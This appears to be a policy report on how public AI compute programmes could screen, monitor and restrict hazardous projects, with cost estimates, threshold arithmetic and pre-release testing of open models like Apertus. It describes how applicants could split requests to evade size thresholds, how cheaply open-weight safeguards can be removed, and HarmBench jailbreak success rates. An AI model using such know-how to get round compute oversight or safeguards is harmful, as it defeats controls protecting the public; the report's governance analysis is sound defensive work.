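Suppose a team fine-tunes an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters on 100 million tokens (words or parts of words) about breaking into computer networks. At six operations per parameter per token, that takes 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, or 29 GPU-hours. With 10 billion tokens it would take about 2,900 GPU-hours, which IndiaAI would still approve automatically. Fine-tuning a model with 32 billion parameters on the 6,000 examples of flawed code that Betley and colleagues used would take less than half a GPU-hour if each example had 500 tokens.

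The EU's compute rules exclude most fine-tuning by design. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, people who modify a general-purpose model take on a provider's legal duties only if they use more than a third of the original model's training compute. If they can't find out that figure and the original model counts as a systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ floating-point operations, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. This fallback threshold is about 80,000 times the compute in the 29-hour example.

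Training after the initial stage on text can make a model much more capable. Radar Digital reports that three successive Claude Sonnet models, versions 3.5 to 3.7, had almost the same results from that initial stage but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capabilities index. Anthropic may have spent heavily on these gains, so they don't prove that a small team could do the same.

NAIRR offers access to commercial models, so a project could build a powerful tool just by sending requests to one, without using any training compute. *More compute, more capability*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that AI agents score higher when evaluators let them use more compute while they work. The institute's earlier results suggested the same for cyber tasks in particular.

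An office can convert cloud credits into GPU-hours. The £400,000 maximum in Britain's Cloud access call would buy 200,000 GPU-hours at £2 each, enough for 2.9 × 10²³ operations. The office can't convert credits for using a commercial model this way, so it would have to ask what the project will do with them. The company that runs the model may refuse dangerous requests, which gives some protection that a downloaded model lacks.

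### Size, subject and data compared

An office could instead choose projects for closer review by their subject, such as viruses or hacking, or by the type of data they use. The table applies the size, subject and data rules to five invented projects. The size rule flags any model above 10²³ operations, and the data rule flags any project that uses genetic or protein data from organisms that cause disease.

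| Project | GPU-hours | Size | Subject | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting how viral proteins escape antibodies | 4,000 | Missed | Flagged | Flagged |
| Fine-tuning an open-weight model to attack software | 2,900 | Missed | Flagged | Missed |
| Training a general language model from scratch | 150,000 | Flagged | Missed | Missed |
| Forecasting the weather | 1,000,000 | Flagged | Not flagged | Not flagged |
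| Sorting X-rays of pneumonia patients | 2,000 | Not flagged | Flagged | Not flagged |

Allocation size is a poor way to choose which of these projects need closer review, because it misses the two with the most obvious potential for misuse and flags a weather model. The Commission's guidelines consider what a model can do as well as its compute, so they exclude a weather model trained with 10²⁴ operations.

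Screening by subject flags both of the projects that screening by size misses, though it also wrongly flags one about X-rays. But it depends on how applicants describe their work. A team could describe its hacking tool as research on "automated software testing", and might even believe that description.

Data type is more factual, and the host site can sometimes check it against the files on the machine. It is most useful for screening biology projects, because dangerous biological models usually need specialised data. It is little use for hacking, because a model can learn either to repair software or to attack it from the same public code.

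The case for a size rule is strongest for general-purpose language models. Their developers may have no dangerous subject in mind and may train on ordinary text, but the finished model could have abilities that nobody planned. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using compute to identify general-purpose models for further scrutiny, such as capability tests, and combining it with other measures over time. That seems right, but the argument doesn't extend to narrow biological models.

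A mixed rule would work better than any of these alone. Staff would read every proposal with a worrying subject or data type, even if it asked for only 10 GPU-hours, and every proposal to train a model with more than 10²³ operations, whatever its subject. When a project starts from an existing model, the office should add the compute used to train that model, so that fine-tuning a large language model counts as work on a large model.

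This last step would flag many harmless projects, since researchers routinely fine-tune large open-weight models. The office could clear most of them by asking only whether the project removes safeguards or adds a hazardous skill. Suppose 100 more applications in 1,000 cross the size threshold. If staff clear 80 of them in ten minutes each and spend an hour on each of the other 20, that adds about 33 hours a year to the 415 in the earlier estimate for hazard screening.

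The office would also need to revisit the threshold every year, but it couldn't keep lowering it indefinitely. If it started at 69,000 GPU-hours and cut the threshold sixfold each year, the threshold would be about 1,900 after two years, low enough to flag every full Gateway award. The office might then just as well review every project closely, or choose projects by their subject and data.

### Counting related requests together

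Applicants could get around a size threshold by splitting their requests, just as they could with IndiaAI's automatic approval. Fourteen requests for 4,999 GPU-hours each would add up to just over 10²³ operations. Splitting doesn't have to interrupt training, because a team can save a partly trained model at the end of one award and resume from that file on the next, even on a different machine.

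In Britain, UKRI does not limit how many Gateway applications a researcher can make, although each must be "standalone". Five awards of 10,000 GPU-hours, each with the permitted 50% top-up, would give one researcher 75,000 GPU-hours, or 1.1 × 10²³ operations, but no single award would come close to the threshold. UKRI could reject an obvious split under the standalone rule, but only if staff notice that the applications belong together.

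The larger AI for Science call allowed each person to lead only one application but set no limit for organisations. Two professors in the same laboratory could therefore each have requested a million GPU-hours for parts of the same model. Totalling GPU-hours by person would miss the combined request, while totalling them by university would include hundreds of unrelated projects.

It would be better to add up the compute used for each model across awards. The EU's 10²⁵ threshold already applies to the cumulative compute used to train a model. The application form could ask whether the project continues from a model, dataset or code that the team produced with another award, and what other public computing the team has received in the past 12 months. Staff could also search for applications with overlapping teams. A match should only prompt someone to read the proposals together, because a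 productive researcher may well have three unrelated projects.

Tracking a team's combined awards is fairly easy within AIRR, where applicants use one central portal. It is harder across programmes. A European team could combine a Fast Lane award with time on a national machine, and neither office would know about the other award unless the team mentioned it or the two offices compared records.

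## Monitoring projects, publishing results and releasing models

Once a project starts, the host site can compare what the team does on the machine with what it promised in its application. The site keeps good records of how much computing each project uses, but it knows much less about what the computing is for.

### What a host site can see

Supercomputer users submit jobs to a scheduler, the software that queues jobs and assigns AI chips to them. The scheduler records who submitted each job, which project it belongs to, how many chips it used and for how long. Host sites need these records to deduct each job's chip time from the right allocation, so they keep them whether or not anyone suspects misuse.

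| Record | What staff can learn | What they still don't know |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduler records | Who ran a job, how big it was and how long it took | What the job computed |
| Chip use and power | How hard the chips worked, and sometimes what kind of model they ran | The training data and the purpose |
| Network connections | Which outside addresses sent or received data, and how much | The content, if users encrypt it |
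| File names and sizes | Whether a project stores large datasets or trained models | Whether the names are accurate |
| File contents | The data, code and trained model | What the model can do, until someone tests it |

In 2022, researchers at MIT published a set of labelled supercomputer jobs and challenged others to identify the type of neural network from records of chip use. A method that does this well could distinguish a vision model from a language model, but it couldn't show whether the language model was being trained to repair software or to attack it.

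Job size is most useful for catching a project that has departed from its plan. Suppose a team is allocated 50,000 GPU-hours and says its largest training run will use 500. If it then trains one model on 400 GPUs for five days, using 48,000 GPU-hours, a simple automatic alert could flag the run. The alert would have to add up consecutive jobs, because many machines limit a single job to about a day, so long training runs are split into several jobs that each restart from saved files.

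Small dangerous projects don't stand out in this way. The 29 GPU-hours needed to fine-tune a large open-weight model on hacking data would appear as one four-chip job lasting about seven hours, and a busy machine runs many jobs like that every day.

### When staff can look more closely

On Discoverer in Bulgaria, staff monitor logs, performance data, network traffic and the file system. Under the policy Kolev wrote, they can monitor the content of network traffic as well as the connections, but only with a justification. They don't routinely read users' data, but may inspect it if the law, a contractual right to audit or a "substantiated security concern" requires it.

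A vague worry that a biology project might be dangerous probably wouldn't meet that standard. Staff could more easily act on a mismatch, because the policy requires jobs and stored data to fit the approved proposal. A collection of viral genomes would look odd in a weather project but normal in a virology project, where the danger is more likely to be.

Discoverer also lets everyone with access to the cluster see each project's account name, limits and consumption. Another user might therefore notice unusual activity, but a start-up's competitors on the same machine can also see when the start-up is training a large model.

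The University of Bristol can ask Isambard-AI users for information about their software, data and results to check that they are following its access terms. It can halt a program to protect the machine, other users' work or its own legitimate interests. If Bristol or UKRI thinks a user is breaking the terms, Bristol can suspend access and discuss the matter with the project leader. It can close accounts after a material breach, or if use of the machine poses a security risk to anyone, including outsiders.

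These powers are broad enough to stop a team that tells UKRI it will study crop diseases and then builds a hacking tool. They are harder to use against a team that does what it proposed, if nobody recognised the hazard when approving the project. Bristol could argue that the work poses a security risk to third parties, but that phrase might not cover a model of viral proteins.

Bristol already has a better procedure for one kind of sensitive research. The Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Acceptable Use Policy* requires researchers to get written permission from a research ethics committee before storing or sharing material that could radicalise people. The university's information security team, the centre's director and another university office should then be told about the approval. Bristol could extend this rule to datasets on dangerous pathogens without inventing a new process.

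Routinely reading every project's files would be a mistake, because they can include patient records, unpublished findings and trade secrets, and most system administrators couldn't judge a virology dataset. Inspecting files only when there is a specific concern seems right, but the programme should tell the host site which projects it approved with conditions. If a team has agreed to leave certain viruses out of its training data, someone at the host site should be allowed to check that it has.

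### Misuse that host sites have found

The best-known security incidents on public supercomputers involved outsiders with stolen logins. In May 2020, centres in several European countries took machines offline after finding intruders. Staff at Edinburgh's ARCHER, then the UK's national supercomputer, disabled access after finding that someone had exploited its login nodes, the computers users connect to first. They later made all users replace their passwords and login keys. The Leibniz-Rechenzentrum and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) also cut off outside access.

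The security team at EGI, a federation of European research computing centres, reported that attackers had used stolen login keys to move from one centre to another. In one of the two incidents it described, the attackers used the machines to mine the cryptocurrency Monero. On at least some machines, the mining ran only at night to avoid detection. EGI published the attackers' network addresses and the names of their malicious files so that other centres could search for them.

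Legitimate users have also stolen computing time. In 2014, NSF's inspector general reported that a researcher had used NSF-funded supercomputers at two universities to mine bitcoin. The computing was worth more than $150,000 and produced bitcoin worth $8,000 to $10,000. Both universities ended the researcher's access, and the government suspended the researcher from federal funding.

Host sites have tightened their controls since then. At Discoverer, for example, staff register each login key centrally and users can't add their own, which makes it harder for an intruder to leave a way back in.

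System administrators know how to find signs of this kind of theft, such as a strange login, a connection to a mining service or a job that doesn't belong to any project. An approved project that produces a dangerous result may show none of these signs.

There is no well-known case of a public compute programme stopping an award because the research itself was hazardous. This is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because a programme has little reason to announce such a decision, and a project leader who received a private warning has even less reason to publicise it.

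### Sanctions, appeals and final reports

PetaSC, which operates Discoverer, can start with a written warning when a project misuses the system. It can also cancel jobs, cut an allocation, lock or delete data, and suspend or revoke access. It records confirmed misuse and may consider it when the same project leader or group applies again. PetaSC counts using much less of an allocation than planned without a good reason as misuse, so a team that pauses work over a safety concern should tell PetaSC why.

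At Bristol, the supercomputing centre handles minor breaches itself and may tell the project leader and the funder. More serious breaches go through disciplinary procedures, usually with access suspended during the investigation. If someone has broken the law, the university may go to the police.

Users at Discoverer can ask for an explanation or appeal, under the procedures in their call or contract. Bristol's access terms and acceptable use policy don't set out an appeal process, although its disciplinary procedures may include one. Appeals matter especially in hazard cases, because staff may have to suspend a project before they fully understand it. A fast appeal would make early suspension easier to justify.

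Final reports give programme officials another chance to notice a problem. Discoverer's regular projects typically have six months to submit them, and a missing report can count against future applications. But PetaSC may delete detailed job records six months after a project ends, and teams must move their project data off the machine within 30 days. An official who finds something worrying in a report may no longer be able to check it against the records.

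PetaSC could fix this by keeping the job records until someone has read and accepted the report. It could also use a report form to ask whether the project produced any model or finding that could cause serious harm, which applicants often can't predict at the start.

### What outsiders can learn about awards

Journalists, other researchers and taxpayers can judge a programme better if they know what it supports. The programmes reveal quite different things.

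| Programme | Information about each award | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| NAIRR | Title, abstract and allocated resources | Anyone |
| IndiaAI | Applicant, organisation, number and type of GPUs, supplier, services, subsidy and duration | Anyone |
| Discoverer | Project account name, limits and consumption | Users of the cluster |

IndiaAI also publishes a running total of its subsidies, which has reached about 13.3 billion rupees. Its list is unusually transparent about money but has no column for a project's purpose. An outsider could learn that a company received 512 chips for six months but not whether it was training a translation model or a hacking agent. NAIRR's abstracts are much more informative about each project's purpose.

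The amended EuroHPC law requires each AI Gigafactory host to send EuroHPC's governing board an audit report and usage data by 31 January each year. These cover only the EU's share of the machine time, and the law's article on Gigafactories doesn't require the reports to be published.

A useful public record would include a short description of each project, the GPU-hours it received and used, and, later, links to its papers and models. For a few hazardous projects, a detailed abstract could help an attacker, so the programme could publish a vaguer description. It could also publish the number of projects it refused, restricted or stopped over hazards each year.

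### The duty to share results

Isambard-AI users must "disseminate the useful results" of all their research to the public and others who could benefit. The University of Bristol accepted this duty in the grant that paid for the machine and passes it on to users. The duty makes sense for publicly funded research, since other researchers can then check the results and build on them.

But the terms contain no exception for results that would be dangerous to publish. A university could point out that it has to share only "useful" results, and that another clause refers to "wider societal benefit". A model that helps someone design a more harmful virus arguably brings no such benefit. This reading is sensible, but researchers shouldn't have to rely on it to avoid a possible breach of contract.

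Export-control law would presumably override the duty to publish where it forbids a release. It wouldn't remove that duty for a dangerous model that is legal to publish.

Discoverer requires non-commercial users to publish their results but lets commercial customers keep theirs confidential. If a university and a company each built the same dangerous model there, the company could keep it private, while the university would need PetaSC's agreement. PetaSC could agree to this in the project contract, which takes precedence over the general policy.

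None of these programmes appears to publish a procedure for withholding a hazardous result. Horizon Europe has a more flexible principle for data, which should be "as open as possible, as closed as necessary". Compute programmes could adopt a similar principle.

Suppose a virology team has used 6,000 of its 10,000 GPU-hours on Isambard-AI when it finds that its model predicts dangerous mutations far better than expected. The team could publish its method, the model's accuracy on a harmless virus and its advice for vaccine makers, and keep the trained model on a secure server where approved laboratories can use it. To allow this, UKRI would need a clause that lets users delay or limit publication with UKRI's written consent, and a deadline of perhaps ten working days for its decision.

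UKRI should make that decision, not the user. Otherwise a start-up could keep a profitable model to itself by calling it dangerous.

### Testing models before release

A host site can halt a running job in seconds, but once people have downloaded an open-weight model, nobody can recall the copies.

Apertus is a good example because its developers published so much about it. It is a family of language models from CSCS, which hosts the Alps supercomputer, and two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) describe in *Apertus* how they trained versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, using up to 4,096 of Alps's chips. *Swiss AI model Apertus one year on* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports more than four million downloads of the models by September 2026.

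The developers ran several safety tests before release, including HarmBench, which measures how often a model complies with harmful requests. These include requests about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cybercrime. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded, so lower numbers are better. A "jailbreak" is a prompt written to get around a model's safeguards.

| Model | All requests | Direct requests | Human-written jailbreaks |
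|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | 31.9 | 10.3 | 36.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.8 | 24.7 | 41.6 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 22.5 | 9.7 | 25.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 10.6 | 13.1 | 10.1 |
| EuroLLM 22B | 8.0 | 5.3 | 8.5 |

Apertus usually refused harmful requests made directly, but simple jailbreaks worked more than a third of the time. Hernández-Cano and colleagues chose not to try to make it resist jailbreaks. They reasoned that anyone can remove an open model's safeguards with further training, and that companies deploying the model should add their own protections.

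That reasoning is sound but incomplete. It also means that HarmBench is the wrong test for deciding whether to release an open model, because it measures how readily the model complies with harmful requests. How much the model could help an attacker once its safeguards are removed matters more, and to measure that, evaluators need to remove the safeguards and test the model.

The developers also tested the models by hand on subjects including chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, dual-use topics and medical disinformation. They concluded that no problem they found justified delaying the release. That was probably correct for a 70-billion-parameter model in 2025, since stronger open models were already available. The developers had filtered the training data for toxic content and personal information, but neither filter specifically targets knowledge about weapons.

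CSCS was both the host site for Apertus and one of its developers. It knew what the model was without inspecting anyone's files, but it was not independent of the decision to release it. When a host site helps build a model, an outside reviewer should examine the safety results.

Version 1.5 came out in July 2026. The smaller model's page, Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus v1.5 8B*, reports better use of external tools and says a technical report with benchmark results will follow "in the coming weeks". The developers may well have tested the new models privately first, but outsiders couldn't examine those results before the release, and the older tests may not apply to a model that uses tools better.

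OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude 9B* describes a model with far fewer safeguards. The EU-funded consortium trained it on about 10 trillion tokens using 1,024 chips of Leonardo, a EuroHPC supercomputer in Italy, and released it for anyone to download. Prelude is a base model, which continues text but hasn't learned to hold a conversation or refuse requests. The consortium warns that the model has not been "aligned, or safety-filtered" and that nobody should deploy it as a chatbot without further work.

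The announcement reports tests of Prelude's language skills and knowledge but none for dangerous abilities. The risk is probably low, because Prelude is small and far weaker than the best open models. Its lack of safeguards also matters less than it seems to, because a capable attacker could remove the safeguards from a more polished model. Releasing a much stronger model this way would be reckless.

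In early 2026, Sarvam AI, one of the companies India's government chose to build national models, released open models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters. It trained them with computing from the IndiaAI Mission. IndiaAI's public list of awards has no column for safety tests or releases, so outsiders can't use it to find out how such models were tested.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act exempts models that developers build and put into service solely for scientific research and development. It also exempts research on a model before the model goes on the market.

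The second exemption covers most work on a public supercomputer. A team can train and test a model on Isambard-AI or Leonardo without taking on a provider's duties. Those duties can begin when the team releases the model. Under the European Commission's guidelines, uploading a model to a public repository is one way of putting it on the market.

A university can't avoid the Act's duties just by calling its model research. EPFL's *Apertus* explains that the model's licence allows commercial use, which is hard to reconcile with "solely for scientific research". The Apache 2.0 licence that OpenEuroLLM chose for Prelude also allows commercial use. Training Prelude took roughly 5 × 10²³ operations, above the Commission's usual indicator for a general-purpose model. Sarvam could have duties too, because the Act covers foreign developers who offer models in the EU.

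How much a developer has to do depends mainly on whether the model counts as a systemic risk.

| Duty | Free, open model without systemic risk | Open model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Policy on copyright | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training data | Yes | Yes |
| Technical documents for regulators and companies that use the model | No | Yes |
| Safety evaluation, including adversarial testing | No | Yes |
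| Risk reduction, incident reporting and cybersecurity | No | Yes |

The Act therefore didn't require safety tests for the first version of Apertus, whose larger model took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, but the developers ran them anyway.

The required summary for Apertus v1.5, the Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), lists the datasets, describes the filters and gives 14 July as the date the model reached the EU market. The institute hasn't signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for such models. AIAL's *Apertus v1.5* (2026), an assessment by a research group in Dublin, gave the summary full marks for completeness but 48 out of 100 for the clarity of its general information. The summary covers training data, so even a perfect one wouldn't show whether the model could help someone make a weapon.

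Regular updates could push Apertus past the Act's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ operations, which would bring stricter duties. According to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland*, the developers made the larger version 1.5 model by training the original on another 2 trillion tokens. That brings its total to about 7.1 × 10²⁴ operations, and roughly 7 trillion more tokens would take it past the threshold. CSCS (2026) expects regular updates over the coming years, so Apertus's developers should probably prepare for the stricter duties now.

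Host sites leave compliance to users. Bristol requires users to follow the AI Act where relevant and accepts no responsibility if they don't. Discoverer requires appropriate risk management and documentation. Neither asks for safety test results before a team takes its trained model off the machine.

### Free computing for open frontier models

The EU now has a legal basis for supporting much larger open models. Article 12b(11) of the amended EuroHPC law lets it give free computing time to European projects that build "open-frontier AI models". It must choose these projects through an EU-wide competition. The finished models "shall be made widely available" to public authorities, scientists and businesses in Europe, and the article makes no exception for models that turn out to be dangerous.

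A competition of this kind has already taken place, although the Commission's announcements don't cite the article. The European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026) offered one project up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's computing capacity for a year. Cineca's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches "Frontier AI grand challenge"* (2026) lists the entry conditions, including at least 400 billion parameters, full compliance with the AI Act and open weights. The summary from Cineca, which hosts Leonardo, doesn't mention a safety test, but the full guide for applicants may add requirements.

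In June the Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn. The European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026) says the consortium's model will be openly available and perform "at the forefront of global AI capabilities".

EUROPA's model could well count as a systemic risk. In a year, 2.5% of Jupiter's chips could perform about 7.6 × 10²⁴ operations, and time on EuroHPC's other machines could take the total past 10²⁵. The consortium would then have to evaluate the model, test it against attackers and reduce the risks it found.

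If those tests showed that the model, without its safeguards, gave substantial help with a biological weapon, the AI Act would require the consortium to reduce that risk. But the competition's rules require open weights. Article 12b(11) by itself may not require open weights, because a model could be "widely available" in Europe through a service that checks its users and keeps the weights private.

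The Commission should settle the conditions for releasing the model with EUROPA before training finishes, because by then the consortium will have used a year's computing and everyone involved will want to launch. They could agree on which dangerous abilities to test for, who outside the consortium will run the tests, and what results would prevent the release of the weights. If the model passes, the consortium can publish it as planned. If it fails, European researchers and companies could still use it through a controlled service while the consortium works on a safer version.

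## Whether public compute programmes should act as safety checkpoints

EuroHPC, NSF or UKRI could easily add hazard questions to their application forms. Whether they should depends on how much harm the questions would prevent and how much good research they would delay. People who worry about AI risk disagree on this, and some make arguments on both sides.

### The case for screening

While NAIRR was still a plan, Heim and Anderljung (2022), in *Comments on the interim report of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, proposed stricter conditions for larger awards. Teams with small projects would describe their plans, agree to a code of conduct and accept spot checks. Large projects would also go through a longer review, and NAIRR could require an outside audit and a policy on publishing the model. Heim and Anderljung reasoned that because computing time is scarce, NAIRR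 has to choose between projects anyway and can consider how carefully each team handles risk.

Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues, in *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review*, wanted the same for Britain's AIRR. They argued that computing hardware is easier to govern than data, algorithms or talent because it is centralised, easy to count and hard to copy. Davies and Vipra (2025), in *Computing Commons*, a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute, suggested that programmes could require safety testing, but warned that overly restrictive conditions might deter valuable research.

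Supporters are right that funders can set such conditions without a new law. Bristol already controls the use of Isambard-AI by contract, and the US government restricted dangerous biology through executive orders and grant rules. Their claim that funders already review proposals is only partly true. IndiaAI approves small requests automatically, and EuroHPC's Playground route checks only eligibility and feasibility, so a hazard check there would be new work.

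Heim and Anderljung also hoped that NAIRR would help set standards for responsible AI. There is little evidence that private clouds would follow a public programme's example. A cloud company that questioned its customers about hazards could lose them to a competitor that didn't.

The NAIRR Task Force (2023) adopted part of the idea. In its final plan, larger requests get stricter review, and an ethics board helps write the criteria for judging proposals. But those criteria concern privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, so a proposal to build a model of viral proteins could meet all of them.

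Award size also has limits as a trigger. Heim and Anderljung suggested setting the thresholds at a fraction of the computing used to train the best models. If the best model took 10²⁶ operations and the threshold were a tenth of that, even the largest award in Britain's open access call would provide only a fifth of the computing needed to reach it. They recognised part of this problem and wanted lower thresholds in fields such as protein folding, where leading models need much less computing.

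### The case for staying open

Few people defend giving compute to every project, regardless of the danger. The case for open access is that a handful of companies build the most powerful models and outsiders need the means to check them. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that the organisations that control computing also decide what gets built and evaluated. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) calls for sustained public investment to reduce society's dependence on large technology companies.

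How much computing outsiders need depends on what they want to check. Heim and Anderljung estimated that a well-known study of anti-Muslim bias in GPT-3 probably needed less than $100 of computing, compared with $9 million to $23 million to train PaLM, a leading Google model at the time. For a study like that, access to the company's model matters far more than computing time. But researchers who want to retrain a model or look inside one need their own machine.

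Independent researchers may also need computing that the companies they study don't own. According to the Center for AI Policy's *A Potential Force-Multiplier for AI Research Investments*, the NAIRR pilot combined $30 million in federal money with $20 million in Microsoft cloud credits and $30 million in support from NVIDIA. The evidence therefore supports publicly funding computing for independent research. It doesn't show that the programme should skip hazard checks, unless those checks would block or badly delay that research.

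Delay is a reasonable worry for a four-person start-up with no ethics office. The screening procedure described earlier would take about 415 staff hours for 1,000 applications. If 54 of those teams waited two working days for a staff member to read their proposals, and 18 of the 54 waited another ten for expert advice, the delays would total 288 working days. That averages less than a third of a day per application, but the 18 teams would bear three-quarters of the total. Losing 12 working days would matter to a team with a three-month award unless the programme extended it.

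Funders can reduce the work by screening after scientific review. NTI's *Guidance for Assessing Biosecurity and Biosafety Risks*, written for organisations that fund biology, recommends checking only proposals that have done well on scientific merit. If a quarter of applicants reached that stage, the 415 hours would fall to roughly 100. This would not work for the fastest routes, which have no shortlist. On these figures, the burden is a good argument against fully reviewing every project but a weak one against a short questionnaire.

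The risk of political interference is harder to dismiss. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* points out that administrators, not users, set NAIRR's rules on eligibility and allocation. Priorities can also change quickly, as NAIRR's did on AI safety. The task force wanted to base its ethics criteria partly on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a 2022 White House document whose priorities a later government might not share. An official with a vague power to refuse "harmful" research could use it to block research on bias, climate or a company with friends in government.

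Leaving out a hazard screen wouldn't stop officials from steering research, because they can already do so by choosing priority areas. A screen limited to a published list of biological, cyber and advanced-AI hazards would give them little extra power. Davies and Vipra recommended independent advisory bodies with members from universities, civil society and smaller companies, and clear rules on conflicts of interest. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* also calls for transparent criteria and independent review. A programme that can't offer these safeguards probably shouldn't let one official refuse a project as hazardous.

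### Sovereignty, growth and general law

Many governments build public compute because they don't want to depend on other countries for it. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, from the Center for a New American Security, counts 185 government-backed AI projects tied to national interests. Governments announced more infrastructure projects in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2024. Óscar López, Spain's minister for digital transformation, said his government was working to "boost the technological independence of Spain and Europe".

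A minister with this aim could see extra checks on domestic start-ups as self-defeating. American competitors can rent chips without explaining their plans to an official, and the same law should apply to a dangerous model whoever paid for the computing. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) makes a similar legal argument. It proposes duties based on training compute, including telling the government before a very large training run and sharing safety test results. The burden on industry would be low, because only a few companies can do such runs, and only once or twice a year.

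General law suits the largest models. The EU's AI Act will apply to EUROPA's model whether or not EuroHPC adds its own conditions, and two sets of safety tests would waste effort. But general law leaves a gap for small projects, because the July 2026 US biology policy allows most purely computational work and the AI Act exempts research models before release.

University ethics committees don't fill that gap either. *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021) explains that under US rules, committees that protect human research subjects should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained. Many therefore decline to review AI research that doesn't directly involve people. Until the law changes, the allocation office may be the only public body that sees a start-up's plan for a hazardous biological model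 before training begins.

The economic part of the argument is even weaker. Lemke and Schneider concluded that the EU's AI Factories suit research on medium-sized models but can't by themselves boost commercial AI across the EU. They suggest remedies including more flexible access for companies and better choices of location. A two-day wait for one applicant in 20 would matter much less than either. A lightly regulated public machine doesn't give a country independence either. CNAS found that more than three-fifths of the projects had a disclosed foreign partner, and an American company was involved in four-fifths of those.

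### Whether more public compute speeds up dangerous AI

A more radical objection is that governments shouldn't be adding AI computing at all, because it speeds up progress towards systems that nobody can control. No prominent group seems to have made this argument about public programmes, but plenty of people want the option of slowing AI down. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that employees of the leading labs had asked the US government to help build the tools to do so.

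The argument could apply to a public machine because AI companies hire students who learned to train large models on it, and anyone can reuse the methods those students publish. Even reserving time for safety research might not help, since some of that research also makes models more capable. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) includes this possibility in its economic model.

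The effect of safety checkpoints in public compute programmes depends on how much of the world's AI computing is public. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the share of supercomputer performance owned by governments and universities fell from about 60% in 2019 to about 15% in 2025. Epoch AI reports that public computing power has grown 1.8-fold a year and private 2.7-fold. If those rates continued for another year, the public share would fall to about 11%.

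Even 15% is probably far too high for the programmes covered here. That figure includes government machines that outsiders can't use, and companies are less likely to publish details of their machines. A rough count of chips gives a much lower figure.

| Public machine or programme | Approximate number of AI chips |
|---|---|
| IndiaAI (May 2025, many of them modest chips) | 34,300 |
| Jupiter | 24,000 |
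| Alps | 10,800 |
| Isambard-AI | 5,400 |
| NAIRR pilot (CSET's early estimate, in H100 equivalents) | 5,000 |
| MareNostrum 5, in Barcelona | 4,500 |
| Total | 84,000 |

Epoch AI estimates that the world had about 16 million H100 equivalents in operation at the end of 2025, so these programmes had about 0.5% of the total. Tripling that share to allow for Frontier, Aurora and other machines missing from the table would still give less than 2%. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives a central estimate of about 1.7 million H100 equivalents for OpenAI alone, about 20 times the table's total.

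At this scale, public compute can't do much to speed up the development of the most advanced general models. Bas and Acelas (2024), in *Compute for Good*, also doubted that European companies would use EuroHPC to compete at the frontier, because each user gets only a small share of a machine and the leading companies have other suppliers. While chips are scarce, each one that goes to a university may leave one fewer for AI companies to buy, but in the longer run public demand could encourage manufacturers to produce more.

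Public compute could make a larger difference to safety research than to AI research as a whole. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* cites an Anthropic estimate that about 6% of research compute went to safety, based on rough labels for one week. Suppose a lab has the 1.19 million H100 equivalents that Epoch AI attributes to Anthropic at the end of 2025, and uses half of them for research. At 6%, its safety researchers would have about 36,000. If Isambard-AI were used only for safety research, it would add 15% to that amount, but less than 1% to the lab's total research compute.

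Several groups that campaign on AI risk support public computing. The Future of Life Institute wants to expand NAIRR to counter the concentration of power, and the Center for AI Policy wanted to make the pilot permanent. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour want governments to prohibit superintelligence but oppose a ban on new American data centres, partly because people could still build dangerous AI without those centres.

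The objection may become stronger as the machines grow. The EU originally planned five Gigafactories. At the minimum size, they would together have 375,000 H100 equivalents, about a fifth of OpenAI's total at the end of 2025. The EU also selected EUROPA specifically to build a frontier model, and the case for limits is much stronger for a project like that than for a 10,000 GPU-hour award.

### Whether refused applicants can simply rent chips

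Refusing someone public compute may achieve very little if they can rent the same chips the next day. The table shows what 10,000 H100 GPU-hours would cost, using rates that IntuitionLabs checked in October 2026 and a November average that Akash Network published for its own marketplace.

| Supplier | Price per GPU-hour | Price of 10,000 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Akash marketplace, average | $2.73 | $27,300 |
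| Lambda or Runpod | $3.99 | $39,900 |
| Amazon, reserved in advance | $5.97 | $59,700 |
| Amazon, on demand | $6.88 | $68,800 |

At $3.99 per GPU-hour, the 29 GPU-hours needed to fine-tune a large model on hacking data would cost $116, and the 4,000 used for the start-up's model of viral proteins would cost about $16,000. Most companies could afford either. The 1.4 million GPU-hours available to one project in Britain's open access call would cost $5.6 million, which few university teams could raise elsewhere.

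GPUs aren't always available to rent. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that on-demand capacity had sold out across all types of GPU in early 2026. Prices were still rising in the autumn, when Runpod's went up by 21% in about two months. A shortage seriously hinders someone who needs 1,000 chips at once, but someone who needs four chips for seven hours can probably wait until they become available.

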